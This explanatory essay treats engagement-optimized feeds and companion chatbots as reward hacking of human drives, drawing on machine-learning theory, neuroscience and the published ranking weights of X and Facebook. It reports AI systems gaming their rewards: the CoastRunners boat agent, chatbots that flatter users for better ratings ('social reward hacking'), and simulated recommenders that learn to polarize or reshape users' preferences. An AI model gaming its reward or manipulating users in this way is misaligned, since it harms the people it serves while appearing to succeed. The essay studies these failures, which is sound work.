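# AI-Optimized Consumer Products as Collective Reward Hacking of Human Motivation

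## What does it mean to say that a product hacks human motivation?

Companies tune many consumer products to users' measurable responses. A recommender system, the software behind a video or social media feed, predicts how a user will respond to each item and chooses which items to show. Developers can train companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or confidants, on user ratings or conversation length. The usual measure is engagement, which covers any use a product can record, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits.

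One view holds that AI-optimized products do to people what "reward hacking" does to an AI system. People's recorded responses increase, but the things those responses used to indicate, such as a good evening or a friendship, do not. Because the same products reach so many people, the loss would fall on whole populations. The view takes its central term from machine learning and much of its psychology from the study of evolution and the brain.

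### Reward hacking in machines

Reward hacking means scoring high on a measured reward while failing to do what the designers meant the reward to measure. The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that an agent that scored high would also race well. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

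The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Charles Goodhart described it in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail in 1902. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but rats without tails soon appeared around the city, and some people began to breed rats for the bounty. John and colleagues add that such failures are often partial and that nobody has to intend them, since blind selection on the proxy is enough.

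Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into a formal test. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, π, and write J₁(π) for the true reward it earns on average and J₂(π) for the proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if two policies exist such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy (here from π′ to π) raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. Take a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner is worse off. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no change of policy can raise the proxy score and lower the true one. So an incomplete proxy can be safe, at least in a small world where the robot either cleans a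 room or leaves it.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when every policy that mixes actions at random is allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant. A constant reward is useless as a guide. Calling watch time a hackable proxy for a satisfying life therefore tells us very little about watch time, because almost any measure would qualify. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the related point that a flawed proxy does harm only when paired with an optimizer that can exploit the flaw.

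*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) gives a more demanding definition. The proxy must track the true reward under some ordinary reference policy, and hacking occurs when the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. This definition suits consumer products better because it requires a baseline for comparison. The baseline might be a feed in date order or an evening without the product, and whether the product counts as hacking may well depend on which one is used.

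The amount of optimization also matters. In several experiments that Skalse and colleagues review, proxy and true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A feed that serves people well when lightly optimized could similarly begin to serve them badly as optimization increases. Hacking is not inevitable, though, and appeared in five of nine settings in one set of tests with deliberately flawed proxies.

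### Sugar and approval

An animal can perceive sweetness but not how many descendants it will leave. In the environments where human taste evolved, sweetness went along with food worth eating, so a liking for it served as an evolved proxy, a feeling or drive that tracked survival and reproduction in ancestral conditions. A candy bar stimulates the taste buds more strongly than any ancestral food did, but its sweetness no longer reliably indicates food worth eating. *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares the candy bar to a data point far outside a machine's training set. John and colleagues draw the same parallel, arguing that a proxy can reflect only the environments that shaped it and that there are endlessly many others.

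Social approval is the other drive that matters here. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the brain responds to being liked or understood in much the way it responds to material rewards, and that rejection activates regions involved in physical pain. Our ancestors lived in small, interdependent groups, where being liked was presumably a fair sign of future help and protection. The evidence for this ancestral function is weaker than for sugar, because it is inferred from brain responses that show only that approval works as a reward now. The inference is still modest, and a count of likes or a chatbot's praise can plainly supply the signal of approval without providing an ally.

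### Wanting and liking

A drive also has two components that people don't distinguish in ordinary speech: the pull toward an experience (wanting) and the pleasure it gives (liking). In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, recalls believing that the two necessarily went together, until experiments on rats changed his mind in the late 1980s. Most of his colleagues had also thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure.

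Berridge's group measured pleasure by facial reactions. Infants, apes and even rats respond to sweet tastes with expressions such as licking the lips, and to bitter ones with gapes. The experimenter delivers the taste directly into the mouth, so the result does not depend on the animal's readiness to go and get food. Drugs that blocked dopamine left the rats' reactions to sweetness unchanged. The group then destroyed the dopamine system, removing 98–99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant regions. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they reacted to sugar in the mouth just as healthy rats do (Robinson and Berridge, 2024, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*). Stimulating the dopamine system made the animals eat avidly, with no added sign of enjoyment.

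Later studies also separated wanting from liking. A rat normally avoids an electrified rod after one or two shocks. When researchers stimulated the amygdala, which feeds into the same circuitry, as rats encountered the rod, the rats touched it again and again and climbed over a barrier to reach it. People given drugs that suppress dopamine report less desire for more of a food or drug but rate it as just as pleasant. Some patients with Parkinson's disease who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors develop compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use, apparently without enjoying the activity more. Robinson and Berridge estimate that up to 45 percent of patients on these drugs may experience strong new urges.

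Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that the separation between wanting and liking is only apparent. In his view, genes specify a single goal that accounts for both the effort to reach a reward and the emotion on receiving it. He bases this partly on economy, since evolution would need to specify each goal only once. That is a reason to expect wanting and liking to go together in normal life, but it does not account for a rat that enjoys sugar and will not cross the cage to get it.

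All of these interventions act on the brain with toxins, electrodes, light or drugs, which is very different from showing someone a video. Robinson and Berridge developed their theory to explain drug addiction, and only later came to think that some especially vulnerable people develop a similar heightened wanting without drugs. The experiments do show that behavior can reflect wanting without reliably indicating pleasure, and a return visit to a product is behavior of this kind.

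A product can also give people pleasure without serving their considered desires, which Berridge distinguishes from both 'wanting' and 'liking'. For example, a player may enjoy every hour of a game and still wish, on reflection, that they had spent the month differently.

### Whose goal gets lost?

Calling something a hack implies that someone's goal has gone unmet. Writers on this subject have at least three such goals in mind, and some don't keep them separate. LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, defines superstimuli as inventions that satisfy desires to the detriment of "survival, reproduction, or other high-level goals", which combines evolutionary outcomes with a person's own aims.

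Contraception shows why a drive's evolved function needs to be separated from what people want on reflection. Sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring. A couple who use contraception satisfy the desire but prevent the offspring. By the standard of reproduction, they have hacked the drive as thoroughly as the boat hacked its score, yet they have got what they wanted on reflection. Natural selection has no interests to harm, so showing that a product diverts a drive from its ancestral function is no evidence of harm. Conversely, a tendency to gain weight easily, which John and colleagues mention, once helped people through lean times but now works against what many people want.

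When engineers call a product an example of reward hacking, they often have the company's goal in mind. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists feeds that promote emotionally extreme content alongside the racing boat as examples of reward hacking. On this reading, the recommender does the hacking. The company set clicks or time on the platform as a stand-in for a goal such as good entertainment, and the software found an easier way to produce clicks. That may be a problem for the company, which has its own reasons to fix it. But if revenue rises with watch time, the company may have lost nothing, even if its users are worse off.

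The goals that matter morally are the user's reflective goals, meaning what a person says they want, or would choose, after thinking it over. If a product reliably leads people away from these goals, they have grounds for complaint, which a gene or a quarterly target could not have. Some economists would reply that people's behavior already shows their preferences. John and colleagues object that defining preferences this way rules out the problem by assumption. They seem right, but rejecting the definition still leaves us needing to find out what people want on reflection.

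### Where the analogy strains

In the boat race, the designers wrote the reward, the agent exploited it, and the designers didn't get what they wanted. With consumer products, the person is the agent with the imperfect reward system and also bears the loss, while an outside optimizer, the company with its software, searches for whatever triggers that system. Someone who buys sweets to enjoy the taste is still fairly close to the boat, because they seek out the reward themselves. A personalized feed differs more because the company sets up the source of reward and earns money as the person keeps returning to it.

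This difference affects the remedy, because machine-learning engineers can repair a faulty reward function but nobody can rewrite the human taste for sugar or praise. Any remedy has to change the product, the incentives behind it or the user's surroundings. The difference also affects blame, because the optimizer here has an owner who profits. And a person, unlike the boat, can notice what is happening and object.

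Human goals also change, whereas the designers of the racing agent knew throughout that they wanted it to finish the race. Kirk and colleagues point out that prolonged contact with an AI system can shift a person's preferences, so the system may partly shape the standard for judging the outcome. A user who comes to prefer the chatbot's company to that of friends might sincerely report being satisfied.

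For chatbots, Kirk and colleagues propose the term "social reward hacking," meaning an AI's use of social and emotional cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions so that the system gains short-term reward, such as a longer conversation or a better rating, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. As in the original sense of reward hacking, the model games a signal that its developers chose. The user supplies that signal and is harmed when it is gamed. Flattery is one of their examples, and they stress that neither side has to intend anything. Their case is conceptual, with illustrations, and they do not establish how often this happens.

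### How the idea developed

The idea has an older root in research on animals, where a supernormal stimulus is an artificial object that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural one does. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, applied it to consumer markets in a 2007 essay. He began with players who had died after days of online gaming and asked how a product could become so involving. He argued that competition was the cause, because if a game that is 5 percent more addictive can take half of a rival's customers, companies will keep raising the temptation well past the point where it harms the buyer. His figures are illustrative and not based on data. He acknowledged that players who lose their jobs cannot pay a subscription, but doubted that this would restrain companies. He also thought that willpower was limited and took effort to use, and he doubted that regulators would do much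 about low-grade harm.

One commenter objected that people who know a temptation is too strong can stay away from it, and that in economic models such self-control is enough unless people underestimate their own weakness. Another had never bought World of Warcraft for fear of becoming addicted, and reasoned that if many customers acted this way, overly addictive games would lose sales. These are good objections, and whether they hold depends on how well people predict their own behavior.

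The psychologist Deirdre Barrett made the argument at book length in *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), applying it to candy, pornography and even weapons. In describing the book, her publisher asks why so many people watch *Friends* instead of going out with their own friends. Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010) contrasted laboratory animals, which return to natural responses once they are back in their natural environment, with people, who live among the stimuli they have made. Barrett was more hopeful than Yudkowsky that people could resist. She thought the most important step was recognizing a supernormal stimulus, after which people could use their large brains to exercise self-control.

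Reward hacking entered the discussion separately, through AI safety researchers, who have treated it as a practical problem since 2016. The two vocabularies have gradually merged, and Kirk and colleagues' term is the clearest case. Campaigners have followed a similar path. The Center for Humane Technology's *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) argues that companies that once competed for attention now compete for people's capacity to bond.

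### Five claims

The view rests on five claims, which could fail separately. Evidence for one is often presented as if it supported them all.

1. **Human drives are proxies that artificial stimuli can overdrive.** The candy bar makes this plausible for taste. Whether a video or a conversation can outdo its natural counterpart in the same way is a further question.
2. **Companies optimize products against the responses those drives produce.** This concerns engineering: what the software predicts, and what its owners reward.
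3. **The optimization lowers what people reflectively want.** Heavy use alone cannot establish this. It takes a comparison with some baseline, and a measure of people's considered goals that is independent of their use.
4. **People cannot easily stop.** If users can foresee the problem and cheaply avoid it, as Yudkowsky's commenters supposed, much of the worry goes away.
5. **The loss is collective.** Individual losses might add up to something visible in population data. Or people might be caught in a collective trap, using a product because others do, though many of them would prefer that nobody had it.

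## How does a feed learn what keeps people watching?

Each time a user opens a social media app, software assembles a new feed in about the time the screen takes to load. X's For You timeline is the easiest to study because X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its code since March 2023, while most other platforms keep theirs confidential. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a single post through the version that X released in September 2025. The audit covers only the published code, which may differ from what X runs, but the overall design is typical of large feeds.

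### From candidates to a timeline

The software first gathers candidates, about 1,700 posts in X's case. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from about 35 other sources, which search for posts that fit the user's interests and past activity. This step is fast and rough, because scoring every post on the platform for every user would take far too much computing. Simple rules then discard duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old. The software also looks up facts about each remaining post, such as whether its author pays for a verification badge.

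Next, a ranking model estimates how likely the viewer is to respond to each post in each of 15 ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reposting it. A second model, which is switched off in the published code, makes 13 such estimates, including whether the viewer will linger on the post, bookmark it or take a screenshot.

The software combines the estimates into a single score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

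Here p₁ is the predicted probability of one kind of response, such as a like, and w₁ is its weight, the number of points a like is worth. The other terms cover replies, reposts and so on in the same way. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities are forecasts of how people will react, while the weights are the platform's own judgment of what each reaction is worth.

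Re-ranking then adjusts the scores. X's code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow its author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a stranger's reply keeps about 56 percent of its original score. X can override these default values. Another adjustment keeps one author from filling the screen. Finally, the software inserts advertisements and other modules, such as suggestions of accounts to follow.

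The platform logs what users do with the posts they see, and engineers use the logs to retrain the model. If many people pause at videos of near-miss car accidents, the retrained model predicts more pauses, and the videos move up in the feeds of people with similar histories. Nobody at the company needs to know that people find near misses gripping, or why. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes this as a loop from behavior to data, to the algorithm, to what people see, and back to behavior. A weakness of the loop is that the logs cover only posts selected by an earlier version of the system, so they can't show that someone would love birdwatching videos if that person has never come across one.

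### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose two posts compete for the top of a feed. The model gives post A a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, and gives post B a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a comment. If likes and comments are each worth one point, A wins by 0.11 to 0.09. If a comment is worth 15 points, A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.04 + 0.75 = 0.79, so B wins. B wins whenever a comment is worth more than 1.5 likes. The ranking changes even though the users and the predictions stay the same. Post B might be a question that starts a friendly conversation or an insult that starts a fight, and the formula gives both the same score if their predicted responses are the same.

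A response with a large weight doesn't necessarily dominate the ranking, because the feed multiplies each weight by the probability of that response. If a viewer has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.05 percent chance of copying its link, the like adds more to the score even when a copied link is worth 40 times as many points.

Because the formula is a sum, a post that few people will reply to can still rank highly if enough people will like it. Li and Gao think this helps misinformation. They class likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. In a collection of posts about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33 percent of the engagement with posts that linked to low-credibility sources, compared with 46 percent for high-credibility sources, when total engagement was the same.

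Li and Gao then built a simulation of X's 2023 system and tried different formulas. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to others, and sometimes increased it. Holding back a post's score until its predicted replies and quotes passed a threshold did reduce it. The users were simulated, though the researchers calibrated them to real posts. The method also treats a reply as a sign of thought, which replies to political posts may not be.

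### The weights X has published

In 2023, X weighted a reply at 13.5, a repost at 1 and a like at 0.5. With those weights, post B would score 0.695 and post A 0.185. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback, such as a user marking a post "not interested," because it let people improve their feeds by rejecting posts. It also noted that platforms change their weights often.

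The 2025 code includes weights for how long people linger on a post, but it doesn't show how much they matter, because all 30 weights default to zero and X sets the real values elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer could therefore establish which responses X predicts but not which ones it rewards. X published a rewritten system in January 2026, but researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) still thought the release was of little use for understanding how the platform works.

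X published actual weights in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists them as about 20 points for copying a post's link; about 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message; about 4 for a follow; 1 for a repost; and 0.5 for a like. With these weights, Post B would still win, but by a smaller margin, 0.27 to 0.10. X didn't explain why a copied link is worth so much. One plausible reason is that people paste links into other apps, where the links may bring someone back to X.

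The weights have kept changing. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, put the weight on "not interested" at −43.2 in August and −55.72 by early December, when the weight on a like was 0.708. At those values, a 1 percent chance that the viewer will reject a post cancels out a 79 percent chance that they will like it. This is one person's reading, done with the help of an AI model, but it suggests that X tries hard to avoid showing posts that people dislike.

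Mick also found that X had begun to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, when a post is labeled as fishing for replies, predicted replies no longer count toward its ranking. Mick couldn't confirm that this was live, because one of the switches isn't in the public code. If it is, X is repairing a proxy that its users had learned to game. X rewarded replies as a sign that a post was interesting, and people started writing posts just to collect them. X has an obvious reason to fix this, since a feed full of bait is bad for business as well as for readers.

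### Facebook's change of target

Facebook made the best-known change to its formula after engagement fell. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, based on internal company documents, describes the decline in 2017 and a plan that Facebook drew up quickly that December to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions." This points system, launched in early 2018, took into account both the type of response and the relationship between the people involved. Axios' *Media Trends* reported at the time that Facebook would also stop using time spent as a measure of success and look instead at engagement such as comments.

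KEYT, a California television station, published details of the scale from an internal note. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15. Facebook based the values partly on experiments that gave some people extra feedback on their posts. It used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write, given the likes, comments and reactions they had received. So a comment was valued partly because it encouraged the person who received it to keep posting. This is a reasonable goal for a social network, but a comment's effect on posting doesn't measure whether readers enjoyed it.

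*People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) reported that use of the service had fallen by roughly 50 million hours a day, and that Mark Zuckerberg presented the fall as a sign that Facebook would be stronger in the long term. The company's willingness to lose so much watching in the short run doesn't fit the simple claim that feeds maximize time. But Facebook hadn't necessarily stopped caring about engagement, since it had just built a new way of rewarding it.

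The new target soon had side effects. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), reporting for the *Wall Street Journal*, described an email that Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, sent to a senior Facebook official in the fall of 2018. Peretti complained that publishers' most divisive material was going viral, which encouraged them to produce more of it. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying," which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters attacked BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's videos and its articles on animals and self-care were struggling to find an audience. Publishers have commercial reasons to complain about ranking changes, and one viral list proves little. Still, we would expect a formula that gives comments many points to favor such posts, because arguments produce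 many comments.

### Time, return visits and surveys

A company can pursue engagement through the weights in its ranking formula and through the goals managers use to judge whether a new version of the formula is an improvement. Engineers usually test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. If the company's goal is time spent, it will tend to keep the changes that increase time, even if the formula itself contains only likes and comments.

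Some evidence about these goals has come out in court. *The child safety trial against Meta kicks off in federal court* (Ruwitch, 2026) covers the opening of a case that four US states brought against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. A lawyer for the states cited an internal email from 2016 that described "teen time spent" as the overall company goal for Instagram. She also cited an internal study of children aged about 10 to 12, which found that people who start using the platforms earlier are more likely to stay and to generate revenue. Meta denies the states' allegations. The email is direct evidence that time was an explicit target for a young audience in 2016, but it doesn't show how Instagram ranks posts today, and the lawyer chose both documents to make her case.

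The internal study also points to retention, or whether people keep coming back over weeks or years. Retention is a somewhat better proxy than minutes watched, because a feed that holds people's attention one night but disgusts them the next day will score badly. But someone who returns every day out of habit and wishes they didn't still counts as a success.

Platforms also survey viewers about the videos they watch. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in a 2021 company post that YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only videos rated four or five stars as "valued watch time," and it trains a model to predict the ratings other viewers would have given. YouTube therefore optimizes for more than raw watch time. The weight it gives predicted ratings relative to ordinary viewing isn't public, so it is hard to know how much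 difference the surveys make.

### Serving tastes or changing them

The formula above scores a viewer's responses to the post in front of them. Some researchers worry more about systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a long period. Such a system can increase engagement by finding things that suit the viewer's tastes, or by changing those tastes so that they are easier to satisfy.

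What a feed shows can depend on how far ahead it optimizes. In a made-up example, a user finishes half of the cooking videos in her feed but only 30 percent of the angry political ones. Suppose that after ten political videos she acquires a taste for them and starts finishing 70 percent. Over the next ten videos, cooking yields five finished videos and politics yields three. Over the next hundred, cooking yields 50, while politics yields 66 (3 from the first ten and 63 from the other ninety). A system that maximizes finished videos over the next ten will therefore show her cooking, while one that maximizes them over the next hundred will show her politics. The second system needs no representation of anger or manipulation, only to have learned that showing her political videos now leads to more finished videos later.

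Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this incentive in simulation. They used records of user interactions to train a model of how preferences change, then used the model to predict how a new recommender would shift those preferences before it was deployed. They also trained recommenders with a penalty for moving people's preferences outside a range the designers considered safe. These recommenders avoided the manipulative behavior and still produced engagement.

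Deciding which changes in preference are safe is harder than penalizing the unsafe ones. People also come to love jazz by hearing it, and few would want a system that prevented this. Carroll and colleagues suggest, as one baseline, how a person's preferences would have developed without the system's interference. This is a sensible starting point, but it may be impossible to say how they would have developed for someone who has used feeds since childhood.

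In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2023) simulated a feed that recommended political content. The program learned to polarize simulated users with its early recommendations, because it could then predict more reliably what they would click on. They call this user tampering, and they argue that the standard technical remedies for a program that interferes with its own reward don't prevent it. The result depends on how the researchers make the simulated users respond to what they see. If real people's political views change less easily, the strategy will work less well or not at all.

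Neither study observed a live platform, and it would be difficult to show that a real recommender had learned such a strategy. An investigator would need to know what the system was trained to maximize and then separate its influence from everything else that changes people's minds. X's published formula scores individual posts by the responses they are predicted to get and has no term for a user's future tastes.

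Tastes could drift even if the system doesn't plan ahead. If watching angry videos makes someone want more of them, each retraining will adjust the feed to that new taste and strengthen it. The MusicLab experiment, which Lerman reviews, offers some evidence from real people for the more general point that rankings reinforce themselves. Participants listened to songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that got an early lead attracted more listeners, and a song's final popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site. A song's quality, as judged by people who couldn't see the rankings, was a poor predictor of its success. However, MusicLab had no personalization, and it measured downloads, so it doesn't show whether people's taste in music changed.

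### Language models in the feed

The newest systems use technology from chatbots. X (2026) describes a ranking model based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The ranking model predicts what each user will do with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. According to Li and Gao, X has kept the weighted sum, so the main change is in the forecasting. Language models can also read the posts themselves. The 2025 code has places for 13 kinds of Grok annotation on each post, including labels for spam, violence and "slop," though the annotations are off by default. Bekavac and Mayer note that the release doesn't define these terms. They also quote Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is working to merge language models with the recommendation systems behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

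Some companies replace the separate steps of gathering and scoring with a single model. These generative recommenders produce a list of items piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. The Chinese video company Kuaishou described one in its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). The model handled about a quarter of the requests to the company's main app and its Lite version, and it increased the time people spent in them by 0.54 percent and 1.24 percent respectively. For someone who watches two hours a day, the larger increase is about a minute and a half.

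## Does more engagement mean that people get what they want?

Nobody has to open Netflix or TikTok, and anyone who dislikes an app can delete it. A product that keeps disappointing its users should therefore lose them, which is the main reason to think that engagement tracks what people want. The argument is strongest for subscription services, whose customers also have to keep paying. Netflix optimizes its recommender for plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for long-term member retention, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which reports a field experiment on the service.

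Personalization also seems to help people find things they like. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated that if Netflix ranked titles by popularity rather than personalizing them, engagement would fall by 12 percent and viewing would become less diverse. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarizes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond its price. Personalized rankings substantially increased consumer surplus compared with a bestseller ranking, although some people gained much more than others.

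Estimates like these usually infer what people value from what they choose. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. They can differ from reflective preferences, which are what people want after thinking it over. Researchers usually try to measure reflective preferences by asking people, and they call the answers stated preferences. A quick answer to a survey may involve very little reflection, so stated preferences are a proxy too.

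### Potato chips and salad

A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have hoped the host would move the bowl. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this situation mathematically for online platforms. They assume that the platform, like the host, only wants to make people happy. The platform can still go wrong because it infers what people want from what they do.

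In the model, each user has an impulsive system and a reflective one. When an item appeals to the impulsive system, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. When it doesn't, the reflective system decides whether to stay. The reflective system also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what the impulsive system will do afterward. Only the reflective system's gains and losses count toward the user's welfare.

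A simplified version shows how engagement can rise while welfare falls. Suppose each item tempts the user onward with probability q, and she leaves the first time an item fails to tempt her. Her average session then lasts 1/(1 − q) items. Each item also has a net value, which is its value to her on reflection minus the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. On a feed where q is 0.9 and the net value is +0.2, she sees 10 items on average and the session is worth +2. On a feed where q is 0.98 and the net value is −0.1, she sees 50 items on average and the session is worth −5. A company that judges the two feeds by session length will choose the second, which gets five times as much engagement but leaves her worse off than if she had never opened the app.

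If a user can foresee that she will stay too long, she won't open the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues use this result to explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. Engagement rises steadily as the company makes the feed more tempting, until the user abruptly quits. But she may keep coming back if she underestimates how long she will stay. She may also end up in the feed without deciding to visit, because a friend sent her a video from it.

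Even a user who predicts her own behavior perfectly can lose most of what a feed could give her. The full model divides a visit into a part that she wants and a part that she doesn't. Say she wants n items on average, each worth v to her, and her time would otherwise be worth w per item. After that, further items are worth nothing to her, but the impulsive system keeps her watching for another q/(1 − q) items on average. So

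value of a visit = n(v − w) − w × q/(1 − q).

With n = 5, v = 3 and w = 1, the part of the visit she wanted is worth 10 to her, and each extra item lowers the visit's value by 1.

| Chance that an item tempts her onward (q) | Average items per visit | Value of a visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | none, because she stays away | 0 |

At q = 0.92 a visit would be worth −1.5, so she doesn't go. Engagement peaks just before that, at 15 items, when a visit is worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this always happens when "moreishness," their term for the temptation to continue, is the only thing the platform changes. The threat of losing users therefore stops a company from making visits worse than useless, but not from taking nearly all the value out of them.

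Users can also benefit from changes that increase engagement, such as when a platform finds better videos or videos that people want to see more of. Often the same change makes a video both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching, and then engagement and welfare rise together for a while before they diverge. They can also diverge without any temptation if people need longer to get what they came for, as when someone sits through a series of instructional videos because the platform didn't offer a single short one. Engagement is a good guide when nothing on the platform is very hard to stop watching and all of it has roughly the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a platform to a bowl of salad, which the host can safely refill.

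Neither the model nor session length can show which apps are chips and which are salad, but the model does give a reason to check whether people stay longer than they meant to. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), which collected people's ratings of their own social media sessions, found that regret correlated only weakly with a session's length (r = 0.20). Regret correlated more strongly (r = 0.48) with the gap people perceived between the time they had intended to spend and the time they spent. This fits the model, in which the harm comes from the unwanted part of a visit. However, people who regret a session may also be more inclined to say that they had planned a shorter one.

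*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what it would take for a user to train her feed by skipping the things she finds hard to resist. Suppose a celebrity video holds her attention for ten minutes on average, while a language lesson, which she values more, holds it for two. If she always accepts the lessons, an algorithm that maximizes minutes will still favor the celebrity videos unless she skips more than four out of five of them. Each skip means giving up a little fun now for better recommendations later, so skipping is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. In Shirali's model, users who look that far ahead can steer the algorithm, while the others are steered by it. Users don't need to look nearly as far ahead if they can signal disinterest with a small extra effort, such as clicking a button.

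### Do people like what engagement ranking shows them?

The most direct test is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), a study of 806 US users of Twitter (now X) recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

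Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), a unit for comparing effects across different scales. Even 0.1 SD is a small effect. But they rated the political tweets that the algorithm chose 0.18 SD lower than those in the date-ordered feed. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75 SD) and left readers angrier (by 0.37 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service, so it increased use with little change in people's stated satisfaction.

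This audit's overall result slightly favors the algorithm, although critics of social media often cite it. The stricter definition of reward hacking requires a loss compared with some baseline. If the baseline is date order, the political tweets meet that definition but the feed as a whole does not. Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the algorithm's tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three to fall, because they assumed that pleasant feelings bring users back. The algorithm seems to have picked tweets that provoked stronger reactions of every kind, which would explain why some of its choices pleased people and others didn't.

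The audit captured people's feeds at a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The date-ordered feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people find many of the accounts they follow through the algorithm.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on their well-being, and neither did switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it. This counts against the idea that either feed makes people much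 happier or much more miserable within two months. It doesn't show that the extra engagement was worthless, because a measure as broad as satisfaction with life might miss a modest improvement in someone's evening reading.

Before the study, 76 percent of these users had the algorithmic feed. It was the default setting, so their use of it may not reveal a preference for the algorithm.

Some recent evidence is more favorable to the companies. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks Facebook users how well a video they have just watched matches their interests. Users said that only 48.3 percent of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had identified as matching their interests did so. Meta then trained a model to predict the survey answers and used its predictions to help rank videos. In a test on more than 10 million users,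 high ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

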